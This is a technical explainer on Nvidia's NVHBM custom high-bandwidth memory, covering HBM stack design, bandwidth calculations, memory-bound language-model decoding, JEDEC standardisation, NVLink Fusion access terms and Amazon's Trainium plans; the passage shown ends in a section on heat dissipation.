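# NVHBM: Nvidia's custom high-bandwidth memory for AI accelerators

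## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why do AI chips depend on it?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of DRAM dies that sits beside a processor inside the same package. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and a die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. HBM differs from the memory in a laptop mainly in how many wires connect it to the processor. An HBM stack has one or two thousand for data alone, while a laptop has around a hundred. The extra wires let the processor read far more data per second, and this rate, called bandwidth, determines the speed of much AI work. All the leading AI accelerators (processors built for AI) use HBM, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025).

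NVHBM is a custom version of HBM that Nvidia announced on 26 August 2026. It moves one circuit, the memory controller, out of the processor and into the stack. In a conventional design, different companies are responsible for the processor and the stack, and an industry standard governs the connection between them.

### An HBM package from bottom to top

The interposer is a thin layer of silicon or organic material that lies under both the processor and the memory stacks and carries the wires between them. A single stack of HBM3E, the generation before the current one, needs more than a thousand of these wires, as Patel and colleagues explain. Neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package substrate can hold wires so close together. The stacks also have to sit directly against the edge of the processor, which chip designers call the shoreline, because longer wires add delay and use more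 energy. Memory can occupy only two of the processor's four sides, since the other two carry the connections that leave the package. Because space along the edge is so limited, designers stack the memory vertically.

The base die sits on the interposer at the bottom of each stack and connects the memory above it to the processor beside the stack. In HBM3E, the base die does little more than pass signals through, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*, a market research note from May 2025. For HBM4, which entered mass production in 2026, SK hynix and Samsung switched to base dies made in a logic process, the kind used to make processors. Samsung makes its base die on its own foundry's 4-nanometre line. TrendForce reported separately that Micron kept an in-house base die for HBM4 and is working with the chip manufacturer TSMC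 on HBM4E, the faster successor. Besides increasing speed, a logic process leaves room on the die for complicated circuits that a DRAM process handles badly.

The core dies, which hold the data, sit above the base die. Most stacks have eight or twelve core dies, and the makers are moving to sixteen. Vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias run through the dies and carry signals and power from each layer to the next, so every die except the top one has them. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a server teardown that found Micron HBM3E stacks with twelve core dies of 24 gigabits each on a logic base die. Each stack therefore holds 288 gigabits, or 36 gigabytes (GB).

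SK hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the supply of these stacks, and each traditionally supplies the base die along with the core dies. The company that designs the processor supplies the two circuits on the processor side, the memory controller and the PHY (Counterpoint Research, *The $Trillion Bottleneck*, 2026). A packaging process such as TSMC's CoWoS then joins the processor and the stacks on the interposer.

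A read begins when part of the processor requests the data at a certain address. The memory controller, on the processor die, determines where in the core dies that data is stored and issues the commands to fetch it. The commands must come in the right order and with the right pauses, because DRAM needs time to open a row of cells before it can read from it. DRAM cells also leak their charge, so the controller must regularly issue refresh commands to restore it. The commands go to the PHY (short for physical layer), the circuit at the processor's edge that drives electrical signals onto the wires. They then cross the interposer to a matching PHY on the base die and travel up through the vias. The data returns by the same path. The processor's designer determines all the timing in this arrangement, so the base die makes no decisions about it.

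### How much data a stack can deliver

The peak bandwidth of a stack follows from two numbers, the width of the interface and the rate at which each data pin transfers bits:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = interface width in bits × rate per pin in gigabits per second ÷ 8

The HBM4 standard specifies an interface 2,048 bits wide with up to 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s) on each pin. Dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes, each stack can transfer up to 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second (GB/s), or about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s). JEDEC, the industry body that publishes the standard, gives the same figure in its release on Business Wire. A processor with eight HBM4 stacks would have about 16 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

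A designer can raise bandwidth by adding wires or by running each wire faster. HBM4 added wires, doubling the width from the 1,024 bits of earlier generations to 2,048. HBM4E keeps that width and raises the rate. The distinction between the two generations is blurry, though, because manufacturers' HBM4 already runs faster than the standard specifies. SK hynix has announced more than 10 Gb/s per pin. Micron's HBM4 runs above 11 Gb/s per pin, for more than 2.8 TB/s per stack, according to Borecraft's *Micron is selling every tier of AI memory at once* (2026), and Samsung reached 11.7 Gb/s in tests.

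For HBM4E the makers' statements stood as follows in late 2026. The third column applies the formula to the stated pin rates.

| Maker | Stated rate per pin | Calculated bandwidth per stack | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 14 Gb/s, scalable to 16 | 3.6 to 4.1 TB/s | Samples since 29 May 2026; mass production planned for the first half of 2027 |
| SK hynix | up to 16 Gb/s | 4.1 TB/s | Samples since June 2026; customers are qualifying them |
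| Micron | apparently not published | not calculable | Production ramp planned for 2027 |

Samsung's (2026) announcement of its samples lists a bandwidth of "up to 3.6 TB/s", which matches the 14 Gb/s rate, not the 16 Gb/s it also presents as possible. SK hynix gives a rate of 16 Gb/s in a company statement carried by DIGITIMES, and Wccftech's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (2026) puts the resulting bandwidth at 4 TB/s. Both companies' samples hold 48 GB in twelve layers.

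Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in *Samsung HBM4E Reaches 17 Gbps per Pin*, for the Korean news site iNews24, that Samsung will present an even faster HBM4E stack at a circuits conference in February 2027. The 48 GB stack runs at 17 Gb/s per pin, which works out to 4.35 TB/s. Nvidia had reportedly asked for 17 to 18 Gb/s. HBM4E bandwidth can therefore range from about 3.6 to 4.35 TB/s per stack, a difference of about 20%, so a comparison with HBM4E is of little use unless it states the pin rate.

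None of this memory was in mass production by the end of October 2026. Samsung told investors that month that it would start in the first half of 2027 and raise output in the second half (Kwon Seo-ah, *Samsung: Next Year's HBM Sold Out*, 2026). SK hynix said on its own investor call that development and customer qualification were on schedule (Park, *SK hynix: Custom HBM Growing in Importance*, 2026). Micron plans to ramp up HBM4E during 2027, starting with a product that follows the JEDEC standard and adding customised versions later (S&P Global, 2026).

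### Why generating text is often memory-bound

A large language model answers a prompt in two phases. The first, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once. The second, decoding, produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Prefill keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy because each weight (one of the model's learned numbers), once fetched from memory, is used for every token in the prompt. In decoding, the processor has to fetch the weights from HBM again for each new token, and it uses each weight only once per fetch.

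It also has to fetch the KV cache. This is the stored record of earlier tokens, a set of numbers called keys and values that the model computes once for each token and then consults at every later step. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), a paper on decoding for a single user, gives its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

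where the first 2 counts keys and values and the last is the two bytes that each number occupies. A model with 32 layers and 32 key-value heads of 128 numbers each therefore stores about half a megabyte per token. At 100,000 tokens that comes to some 52 GB. *PackKV* (2025), a paper on compressing the cache, reports almost the same for a CodeLlama model with 7 billion weights: 50 GB of cache against 14 GB for the weights themselves. Many newer models share key-value heads in order to shrink this burden, and cutting 32 heads to 8 would bring the 52 GB down to 13.

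The same paper on single-user decoding derives a minimum time for each step by adding the bytes of weights to the bytes of cache and dividing by the peak bandwidth. For example, a hypothetical model with 20 billion weights at two bytes each has 40 GB of weights. If a conversation's cache has reached 10 GB, each step moves 50 GB. On a hypothetical accelerator with 5 TB/s of memory bandwidth, that takes at least 10 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 100 tokens per second. Applying the weights takes one multiplication and one addition each, or 40 billion operations in all. If the accelerator can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second, it finishes them in 0.04 milliseconds, and its arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of the step. Such work is called memory-bound because doubling the bandwidth would halve the minimum time, while faster arithmetic would make almost no difference.

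Operators reduce the problem by serving many users together. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that each step then reads the weights once for the whole batch but a separate KV cache for each user. With eight users in the example, a step moves 40 GB of weights and 80 GB of cache, and it takes 24 milliseconds. Each user gets about 42 tokens per second, but the accelerator's total output rises from 100 to 333. Every token still requires reading 10 GB of cache, so at 5 TB/s the total cannot exceed 500 tokens per second, however many users join. This is why *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, holds that attention, the part of the model that reads the cache, stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size during decoding. Other parts of the model can become limited by arithmetic once the batch is large enough, and the review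 classifies prefill as limited by arithmetic too.

These are minimum times, and real systems are much slower. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) compared such estimates with measured times on two generations of Nvidia hardware. On the 2022 H100, the simple estimate of decoding time was off by 35% to 47%. On the newer GB300, the average error was 56%. The paper attributes the H100 gap to fixed delays that dominate when batches are small, such as the overhead of launching many small computations and the time the host computer spends on each step. More bandwidth does not shorten these delays.

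If the 10 milliseconds of memory traffic in the invented example is 40% less than the real step time, the real step takes 16.7 milliseconds. Doubling the bandwidth then saves 5 milliseconds, and if the rest of the step takes as long as before, the model runs about 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Decoding depends on memory bandwidth, heavily so with long conversations and many users, but increasing bandwidth by a given percentage should usually increase speed by a smaller percentage.

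### What JEDEC standardises

The memory controller and the PHY on one side of the interposer have to work with a base die that another company designed. JEDEC's standard makes this possible by defining the interface between them. For HBM4, the interface is 2,048 bits wide and divided into 32 channels of 64 bits, which handle requests independently. The standard also sets the signalling rate and a short list of permitted voltages. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC finalizes HBM4 memory standard with major bandwidth and efficiency upgrades* reports that HBM4 remains compatible with existing HBM3 controllers, so a designer can build one controller that works with either generation. The standard also covers the height of the stack, because the memory has to be level with the processor beside it.

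Companies that buy HBM and companies that make it both help write the standard. James (2025), writing for the engineering site All About Circuits, lists AMD, Nvidia and Google among the contributors to HBM4, alongside the memory maker Micron. Both groups benefit because a company can design one processor around the standard and buy interchangeable stacks from several makers, while a memory maker can offer one product to many customers. For example, Borecraft notes that all three makers build HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. HBM was scarce in 2026, so a buyer tied to a single supplier would have been at serious risk of a shortage.

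Stacks from different makers are interchangeable but not identical, because the standard leaves the internal design to each maker. Patel and colleagues describe the layout of the through-silicon vias as proprietary and one of the main ways manufacturers compete. Large customers still test and qualify each maker's stacks before buying in volume. They also press for speeds well above the standard, which is why HBM4 runs at 10 or 11 Gb/s rather than the 8 Gb/s in the specification.

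The standard also has a drawback. Its interface has to be conservative because it must work between any compliant processor and any compliant stack. Counterpoint Research describes the result as very wide and very slow, with more than two thousand signal pins per stack, each running at a modest rate. All those pins need a PHY along the processor's edge, where space is most limited. A company that designs both ends of the connection, as Nvidia does with NVHBM, doesn't have to use that interface.

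## What did Nvidia announce, and who can use it?

Nvidia announced NVHBM on 26 August 2026 in two blog posts, a short one on its corporate site and a longer one for engineers. In both, Nvidia claims that NVHBM delivers up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E, uses 15% less power, and makes up to 25% more area available on the compute die of an XPU. XPU is an industry term for any AI accelerator, but here it usually means one that a cloud company designed for its own use.

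The bandwidth and area figures are maximums, but it is unclear whether the power figure is. Nvidia's corporate post and the text of its technical post both give 15%, while a table in the technical post gives "up to 15%". Neither post includes test results or the conditions behind the numbers. The technical post also gives estimates for interface area, data-centre power and overall performance.

Nvidia designs the base die, including the memory controller and the interface to the processor, but will not manufacture any memory. Memory companies will validate and sell the finished stacks. They also share some of the design work, since Nvidia describes the base die as "designed and validated with leading memory vendors". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* (2026), NVHBM does not replace ordinary HBM, which the same companies will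 keep selling to everyone else.

Nvidia also writes that it is establishing a "standard NVHBM implementation" with several suppliers. This means that different memory makers will offer stacks built to one Nvidia design, so a chip designer has less work to qualify each supplier's version. It is not a JEDEC standard, and the chip designer would still depend on Nvidia for the design.

### What NVLink Fusion provides

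NVHBM is available only through NVLink Fusion, a programme that Nvidia launched in May 2025 to let other companies connect their chips using NVLink. NVLink is Nvidia's network for connecting the processors inside a rack, and Nvidia had built it mainly for its own chips. It is fast enough for the processors to work on one large model together, almost as a single machine. Nvidia calls a group of processors connected in this way a scale-up domain.

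A partner brings its own XPU or CPU, and Nvidia offers the parts around it. The NVLink Fusion chiplet is a small die that connects the partner's processor to the NVLink network. NVLink switches carry traffic between all the processors in the rack. NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip) is a separate connection that joins an XPU to a CPU. Partners can also use MGX, Nvidia's family of server and rack designs, and work with outside firms that design chips or build systems for the programme.

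For example, a cloud company could focus on designing an XPU for its own recommendation models and install it in the same type of rack as its Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia argues that this shortens development and makes it easier to shift capacity between the two kinds of chip. Nvidia also benefits because it can still sell the network and other components to a customer that designs its own accelerator.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils NVHBM Memory To Turbocharge AI Chip Speeds By 30%* describes the programme as a licensing scheme and names Amazon, Marvell, MediaTek, Fujitsu, Arm, Cadence and Samsung among its supporters. Few of these companies are obvious buyers of NVHBM; Cadence, for instance, sells chip-design software. Samsung also manufactures processors for other companies and could have joined for that reason, so its membership doesn't show that it will make NVHBM.

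### Why membership is a condition

Nvidia has not explained why it restricts NVHBM to the programme, but part of the reason is probably practical. NVHBM has a custom PHY and a narrower interface than standard HBM, so a processor designed for a JEDEC stack cannot use an NVHBM stack instead. The processor needs Nvidia's interface too, so its designer needs some agreement with Nvidia even if a memory maker sells the stack.

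However, that agreement would not have to involve NVLink. The memory link runs between two dies in one package, while NVLink connects the package to other processors, and a chip could in principle use either without the other. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*, the chip designer Marvell announced the same basic idea in December 2024, with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as collaborators. TechRadar quotes Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research as saying that the distribution is new but the technology is not.

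The restriction looks mostly like a commercial choice. *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026), an analysis for DIGITIMES, calls NVHBM a managed form of custom HBM, meaning HBM with a base die designed for a particular customer or platform. Weng argues that Nvidia is extending its competitive advantage from GPUs to the memory of other companies' chips, and wants to define how those chips connect to memory and to each other. This is an outside analyst's interpretation, but it fits the terms of access, which require a company that wants the memory to enter a programme built around Nvidia's network.

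Nvidia has not said whether those terms let a member use NVHBM in a chip that has no NVLink connection. If they do, they amount to little more than a licence agreement. If every NVHBM chip must also carry the NVLink chiplet, a company with its own network would have to support Nvidia's as well to get the memory.

### What Amazon has committed to

The only customer Nvidia has named is Annapurna Labs, the Amazon group that designs Trainium AI chips. Annapurna used to be part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Since a reorganisation in December 2025, it has belonged to a separate division that reports directly to Amazon's chief executive (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*).

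Amazon's commitment to NVLink Fusion is older and more specific than its commitment to NVHBM. In December 2025, at AWS's annual re:Invent conference, Nvidia announced that AWS would support NVLink Fusion in several of its own designs, including the forthcoming Trainium4. The August 2026 post repeats this and adds that Annapurna "will be the first to work on NVHBM". It describes Trainium4 as the first Trainium chip to support NVLink Fusion but doesn't say it will use NVHBM. In the same post, Nafea Bshara, a vice president at Annapurna, says he looks forward to a collaboration that will benefit "future AWS infrastructure designs", but he doesn't mention a chip.

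Amazon and Nvidia announced a wider partnership at the same time. According to the Chinese version of the announcement, which appears in IT168's *AWS and Nvidia Expand Strategic Collaboration* (2026), Annapurna will adopt NVHBM and work with memory suppliers so that Trainium can use faster and more efficient memory. "Adopt" is stronger than "work on", though it may only be a translator's choice. The announcement does not specify which generation of Trainium will use the memory. By contrast, Amazon gives a quantity and dates for the GPUs in the same deal, with 2 million more in 2027 and 2028.

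Press coverage soon conflated the two commitments. StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* includes "With Amazon's Trainium4 First in Line" in its headline, but the article connects Trainium4 only with NVLink Fusion. Counterpoint Research also linked NVHBM to Trainium4. TechRadar pointed out that Amazon had not specified a chip, and HotHardware that it had not committed to anything specific. Given the joint announcement, HotHardware slightly understates Amazon's commitment, but both are right that the commitment doesn't specify Trainium4. If NVHBM requires a chip that supports NVLink Fusion, Trainium4 is the earliest Trainium that could use it, but that doesn't establish that Amazon plans to use it there.

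Amazon appears not to have settled the matter at re:Invent in December 2026. In his keynote on 1 December, the AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that Trainium4 would have five times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3 and twice the capacity. He expected servers with the chip to start entering production in the second half of 2027. The keynote extracts in Haranas (2026), *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, don't mention NVHBM or NVLink Fusion. Writing for Nvidia the same day, Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, summed up the August partnership as covering GPUs, CPUs, networking, open models, data processing and robotics, but did not mention memory.

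Two days later AWS gave more detail on Trainium4 in a technical keynote. Zhidongxi's *AWS Year-End Technical Keynote* (2026), a Chinese report from the conference, describes systems of up to 1,152 connected chips and doubled bandwidth on NeuronLink, Amazon's own link between chips. This doesn't rule out a version of Trainium4 with NVLink. The main news about memory at the conference concerned SRAM, a fast kind of memory on the chip itself. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reports that Amazon now pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that holds data in SRAM and handles decoding.

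The increase in Amazon's memory bandwidth target for Trainium4 might seem to point to NVHBM. According to Zhidongxi, the target a year earlier was four times Trainium3's bandwidth. Amazon disclosed the new target, five times Trainium3's, after Nvidia announced NVHBM. The increase is 25%, close to the 30% gain that Nvidia claims for NVHBM.

Standard memory could explain it equally well. Trainium3 has 144 GB of HBM3E and 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth, so Trainium4 should have about 288 GB and 24.5 TB/s. Amazon has not published the number of stacks, but six stacks of 48 GB or eight of 36 GB would provide that capacity. With six, each stack would have to deliver 4.1 TB/s, which is what standard HBM4E provides at 16 Gb/s per pin. With eight, each would need 3.1 TB/s, or about 12 Gb/s per pin, up from 9.6 Gb/s under the old target. Memory makers have announced standard parts that reach all of these rates.

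The schedule also makes it doubtful that Trainium4 will use NVHBM. Using NVHBM requires laying out the compute die around Nvidia's interface, and chip designers fix such decisions long before production. Garman said in December 2026 that Trainium4's chip-level performance was already higher than AWS had projected, which suggests the design was well advanced. Only three months earlier, Nvidia was still describing Annapurna's work on NVHBM in the future tense. The two companies may have started in private much sooner, but without evidence of that, a later Trainium is the more likely first user.

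### What Nvidia has not disclosed

Nvidia's posts omit most of what a chip designer would need to know before choosing NVHBM over a standard stack. Prospective partners may know more, since companies often share such details with customers under confidentiality agreements. As of early December 2026, Nvidia did not appear to have published any of the following.

| Missing fact | What Nvidia has said | Why it matters |
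|---|---|---|
| Names of the memory suppliers | There will be several "leading memory partners" | A buyer cannot judge how secure the supply is |
| Shipping date | Nothing | A designer cannot match NVHBM to a chip's schedule |
| Price | Nothing | The gains may or may not justify the cost |
| Pin count | The interface is narrower than that of standard HBM | Outsiders cannot work out how fast each pin runs |
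| Capacity per stack | Nothing | Capacity limits the size of the model and KV cache that a chip can hold |
| The HBM4E part used for comparison | It is "standard HBM4e" | Stated speeds for HBM4E differ by about 20% between parts |

The last omission affects every percentage in the announcement. TechRadar writes that Nvidia measured NVHBM against HBM4E samples, but Nvidia's posts do not mention samples or measurements. Nvidia once compares its interface area with "the JEDEC HBM4e standard", so it may have calculated from the specification instead of testing any maker's product. Makers' parts are usually faster than the specification requires, so a 30% lead over the specification could be much smaller against the fastest HBM4E on sale when NVHBM ships.

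## How does NVHBM differ from standard HBM4E?

In a standard HBM4E system, the memory controller is on the processor and sends DRAM commands to the stack. NVHBM puts the controller in the stack's base die, so the processor sends only read and write requests, and the base die generates the commands. The processor and base die can therefore communicate over a narrower link designed by Nvidia instead of the JEDEC interface.

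Nvidia has not published a detailed specification, so much of what follows draws on studies of similar designs. The closest, *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026), simulates an HBM4 stack with the controller in different places. It models one channel in detail, scales the results to 32 channels, and estimates area and power from circuit designs and published data. The results apply to NVHBM only as far as Nvidia's design resembles the simulated one.

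### What a memory controller does

Yogananda and Li divide the controller into five parts. The front end translates an address into a physical location in the stack. Queues and buffers hold the waiting requests and their data. The scheduler chooses the next DRAM command, the maintenance engine keeps the stored data intact, and the error-correction logic checks the data that comes back.

Scheduling is complicated because of how DRAM is built. Each core die contains many grids of memory cells, called banks, that can work at the same time. HBM4 has 256 banks per die, twice as many as HBM3E, according to ServeTheHome's report from the annual Hot Chips conference, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A bank can have only one row of cells open at a time. If the data is in the open row, the controller can fetch it with a single read command. Otherwise it has to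 close that row, open the right one (called activation), wait, and then read.

The order in which the controller handles requests therefore matters. If requests for rows A, B, A and B reach the same bank and the controller handles them in that order, it has to open a row four times. If it handles both requests for A first, it opens a row only twice. While one bank is opening a row, the controller sends commands to other banks to keep the data wires busy. This requires it to track the state of every bank and enforce the minimum delay between commands.

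Refreshes and protection against RowHammer interrupt this work. In Yogananda and Li's model, each refresh makes a bank unavailable for 280 nanoseconds. RowHammer is a fault in which opening one row many times disturbs the data in neighbouring rows. To protect against it, the controller counts activations in each bank and issues a protective command when the count reaches a threshold.

HBM has had two layers of protection against errors since HBM3. According to ServeTheHome's report of the Micron talk, the DRAM die has its own error-correcting code, and each 256-bit access carries 16 extra bits for the wider system to use. In a standard system, the controller on the processor uses these bits to check the data again when it arrives.

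### Following one read request

Suppose a compute core needs 32 bytes of a model's weights that are not in the processor's caches. In a standard HBM4E system, the controller on the processor turns the request into commands to open the right row and read from it. The commands cross the interposer on dedicated wires and pass through the base die to a core die.

The 32 bytes, or 256 bits, return through the base die. Each HBM4 channel is split into two pseudo-channels with 32 data wires each, so the data crosses the interposer in eight transfers. This takes one nanosecond at 8 Gb/s per wire. The controller then checks the data for errors and passes it to the core.

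In NVHBM, the request goes to a much simpler circuit at the processor's edge, which only has to send it over the link and match the reply to the processor core that sent it. The controller in the base die receives the request, locates the data and schedules the commands, which travel only inside the stack. When the data comes down from the core die, the base die returns it over the link. The processor doesn't need to track which rows are open or when a bank is refreshing.

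| Step | Standard HBM4E | NVHBM |
|---|---|---|
| Compute core asks for data | Request goes to a controller on the processor | Request goes to a link interface on the processor |
| Locating the data and scheduling commands | On the processor | In the base die |
| Crossing the interposer | DRAM commands go out and data returns over the wide JEDEC interface | Requests go out and data returns over Nvidia's narrower link |
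| Base die | Relays signals | Runs the controller and issues DRAM commands |
| Core die | Opens the row and returns the data | Presumably the same; Nvidia has announced no change |
| Final error check | On the processor | Not disclosed |

The last row of the table is uncertain because Nvidia hasn't described how it divides the controller's functions. Yogananda and Li tested one design that moves the whole controller into the base die and another that leaves address translation and error correction on the processor. Nvidia's phrase, "moving the memory controller into the 3D HBM stack", could describe either. The two designs send the same traffic over the link and save similar amounts of processor area, but they differ in error detection. If the processor does the final check, it can catch errors from both the memory and the link. If the base die does it, the link needs its own error detection.

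### Why the link can be narrower

The standard HBM interface uses many wires, each running at a relatively low speed, because it grew out of DRAM. *On-Package Memory with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe)* (Das Sharma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory interfaces use shared wires that carry data in both directions, at speeds that DRAM manufacturing processes can support. Those processes are good at making dense memory cells but poor at making fast transistors. Using many wires also avoids the delay of combining data onto fewer, faster wires and separating it again at the other end.

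A base die made in a logic process can have much faster circuits, so it can use a die-to-die link like those that connect two compute dies in the same package. UCIe, an open standard for such links, allows 32 Gb/s per wire, and its latest version allows 64 Gb/s, while HBM4E runs at 12 to 17 Gb/s. Computers made a similar change in 2003, when the shared PCI bus for expansion cards gave way to the faster point-to-point links of PCI Express, as Das Sharma and colleagues note in their conference slides.

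Moving the controller makes the faster link easier to use. A link that carries DRAM commands must preserve their exact timing across the interposer. But read and write requests can wait in a buffer, or the sender can repeat them after an error. The processor also needs fewer details of the memory behind the link. Das Sharma and colleagues describe these requests as independent of the memory technology, so in principle the same processor interface could work with a later generation of DRAM.

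However, a narrower link doesn't require moving the controller. Das Sharma and colleagues also propose keeping the controller on the processor and sending HBM commands over a UCIe link. Yogananda and Li simulated a similar arrangement, and its bandwidth was within about 0.3% of the standard interface's. Moving the scheduler into the base die reduced link traffic by 26% for random requests, because the commands to open and close rows no longer crossed the link. It increased traffic by 12.5% for sequential reads, because a request takes more bits than a DRAM command and few rows need opening. A language model reads its weights in long sequences, so its traffic is probably closer to the sequential case.

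The speed that each wire needs depends on how many wires there are:

relative speed per wire = relative bandwidth ÷ relative number of wires

For example, an interface that carries 1.3 times the data over one third of the wires must run each wire 1.3 ÷ ⅓ = 3.9 times as fast. If the standard interface has 2,048 data wires at 12 Gb/s, the replacement would have about 683 wires at 46.8 Gb/s. The one third is only an illustration, because Nvidia has not disclosed how many wires, or lanes, NVHBM has.

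This calculation also assumes that every wire can carry data in either direction, as in standard HBM, but most fast links use separate wires for each direction. Yogananda and Li's link, for instance, has 512 wires each way at 32 Gb/s. Each direction carries 512 × 32 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, the same as a standard HBM4 stack. The wires run four times as fast as HBM4's, but the total number of wires only halves because reads and writes each need full bandwidth.

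If the 683 wires were split evenly between reads and writes, each would have to run at about 94 Gb/s to deliver the full 1.3 times bandwidth on reads, well above UCIe's maximum of 64 Gb/s. If Nvidia uses about a third as many wires as HBM4E, it probably gives more of them to reads than to writes, or sends data both ways on the same wires. An uneven split would suit AI inference, which reads far more than it writes. Das Sharma and colleagues propose twice as much bandwidth for reads as for writes in their HBM design.

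The size of the PHY isn't enough to work out the number of wires either, because the area per wire can also change. Yogananda and Li's design halved both the number of data wires and the area per wire, which made the PHY about 75% smaller.

### Where the extra bandwidth has to come from

Data passes from the core dies through the vertical connections to the link, and the slowest of the three limits the stack's bandwidth. If the core dies and vertical connections can supply only 3 TB/s, a faster link that can carry 4 TB/s will still deliver only 3 TB/s.

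In Yogananda and Li's simulation, which left the vertical connections unchanged, moving the controller into the base die changed bandwidth by no more than about half a percent. A controller there can use the DRAM slightly better because refresh commands no longer compete for space on the wires from the processor, but in a stack of sixteen dies this raised bandwidth by less than 0.2%. Nvidia claims a gain of up to 30%, so nearly all of it must come from moving more data out of the DRAM and through the stack.

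Nvidia attributes NVHBM's bandwidth to the design as a whole. Its posts don't explain how the design achieves that bandwidth, and they don't mention the core dies or the vias. Custom HBM usually keeps the standard core dies. *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4, HBM4E* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the custom HBM4E described by TSMC and its partners in 2025 combines a new base die with standard HBM4E core dies. *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026) reports that Samsung also plans to use the same core dies for standard and custom stacks.

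Standard core dies might be enough if the bottleneck in an ordinary stack is its interface to the processor. Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), another account of the Samsung talk, explains that each generation of HBM needs more bandwidth within the stack and between the base die and the processor. Within the stack, makers can add more vias or pack them more closely. The connection to the processor is harder to improve because its PHY is already the largest block on the base die. A more compact link would relieve that limit.

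Whether HBM4E core dies can supply enough bandwidth for NVHBM depends on which HBM4E speed Nvidia used for comparison. Tom's Hardware lists HBM4E at 12 Gb/s per pin, or about 3.1 TB/s per stack. A 30% increase would bring that to 4.0 TB/s. Standard HBM4E stacks that run at 16 Gb/s per pin already deliver 4.1 TB/s, so their core dies could supply NVHBM unchanged. If Nvidia instead started from one of those faster stacks, NVHBM would need 5.3 TB/s, which is more than any maker has announced for HBM4E and would probably require faster core dies or more vias.

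SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's HBM4 reached 13 Gb/s per pin with four times as many vias and a circuit that compensates for manufacturing differences between the stacked dies. Adding vias takes up space on every core die and would require a memory maker to change its DRAM design. If NVHBM needed more vias, it would lose part of the advantage of sharing core dies with standard products.

NVHBM's bandwidth gain seems likely to come from making full use of fast core dies, since Nvidia describes NVHBM as "a custom HBM base-die technology". If so, a standard stack with the same core dies and a sufficiently fast interface could come close to the same gain.

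### A smaller interface on the compute die

Nvidia attributes the area savings mainly to the redesigned PHY. It says the narrower interface also simplifies routing through the interposer. Fewer wires need fewer routing tracks, but each must carry a faster signal, which is more sensitive to noise and wire length.

Yogananda and Li also estimate that most of the area saving comes from replacing the PHY. A standard HBM4 PHY in their model is 8 mm wide along the processor's edge and 2.5 mm deep, or 20 mm². Eight small link modules replace it, and together they are about 3.1 mm wide and occupy 4.9 mm². Moving the entire controller as well brings the saving to 16.85 mm² per stack, of which the controller's own circuits account for only 1.8 mm². In the same model, a design that moves only the maintenance functions and keeps the wide interface saves 0.24 mm² and no space along the edge.

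A saving of 16.85 mm² per stack comes to about 135 mm² for a processor with eight stacks. The result depends heavily on the size of the standard PHY. GUC, a Taiwanese chip design company, gives 15 mm² for its HBM4E PHY. With that figure, the saving in Yogananda and Li's model falls to 11.85 mm² per stack, or 95 mm² for eight.

Faster memory reduces the benefit further. The link in the model needs more wires to carry more data, while the standard PHY can run its existing wires faster without growing. The link saves 61% of the edge that each stack occupies at 8 Gb/s per pin, but 37% at 13 Gb/s. NVHBM has to be faster than HBM4E, so Nvidia needs a denser or faster link than the one in the study to save as much.

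Moving circuits to the base die frees area on the processor for more arithmetic units or on-chip memory. This is valuable because the largest AI processors are already near the maximum size that chipmaking equipment can print in one piece. In most custom designs, the base die has room for these circuits. Samsung notes that a stack's footprint depends mostly on the core dies and that much of a standard base die contains only wiring.

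The freed space along the edge is harder to use for more memory, although Tom's Hardware suggests that narrower interfaces would let a processor connect to more HBM stacks. An HBM4 stack from SK hynix measures 12.8 by 11 mm, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so it is wider than the 8 mm PHY it connects to. Shrinking the PHY to 3 mm therefore doesn't let the stacks sit closer together. The stacks can't easily move further from the processor either, because the dense type of UCIe link reaches only about 2 mm. Unless Nvidia's link reaches further, designers will probably use the space between the memory interfaces for other connections or compute circuits.

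A controller in the base die also lets two compute dies share one stack. Yogananda and Li found that when only one compute die needed data, a shared controller gave it 1.72 times the throughput it would get from a fixed half of each channel. A controller on one of the compute dies achieved almost the same result, but each compute die would then need its own wide interface. Nvidia has not announced stack sharing for NVHBM.

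### Heat has to escape through the DRAM

The base die is hard to cool because the heat sink is on top of the package, and most of the base die's heat has to pass through all the core dies to reach it. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) explains that the inner DRAM dies are particularly hard to cool because other dies surround them and the neighbouring processor adds heat through the interposer and the shared lid.

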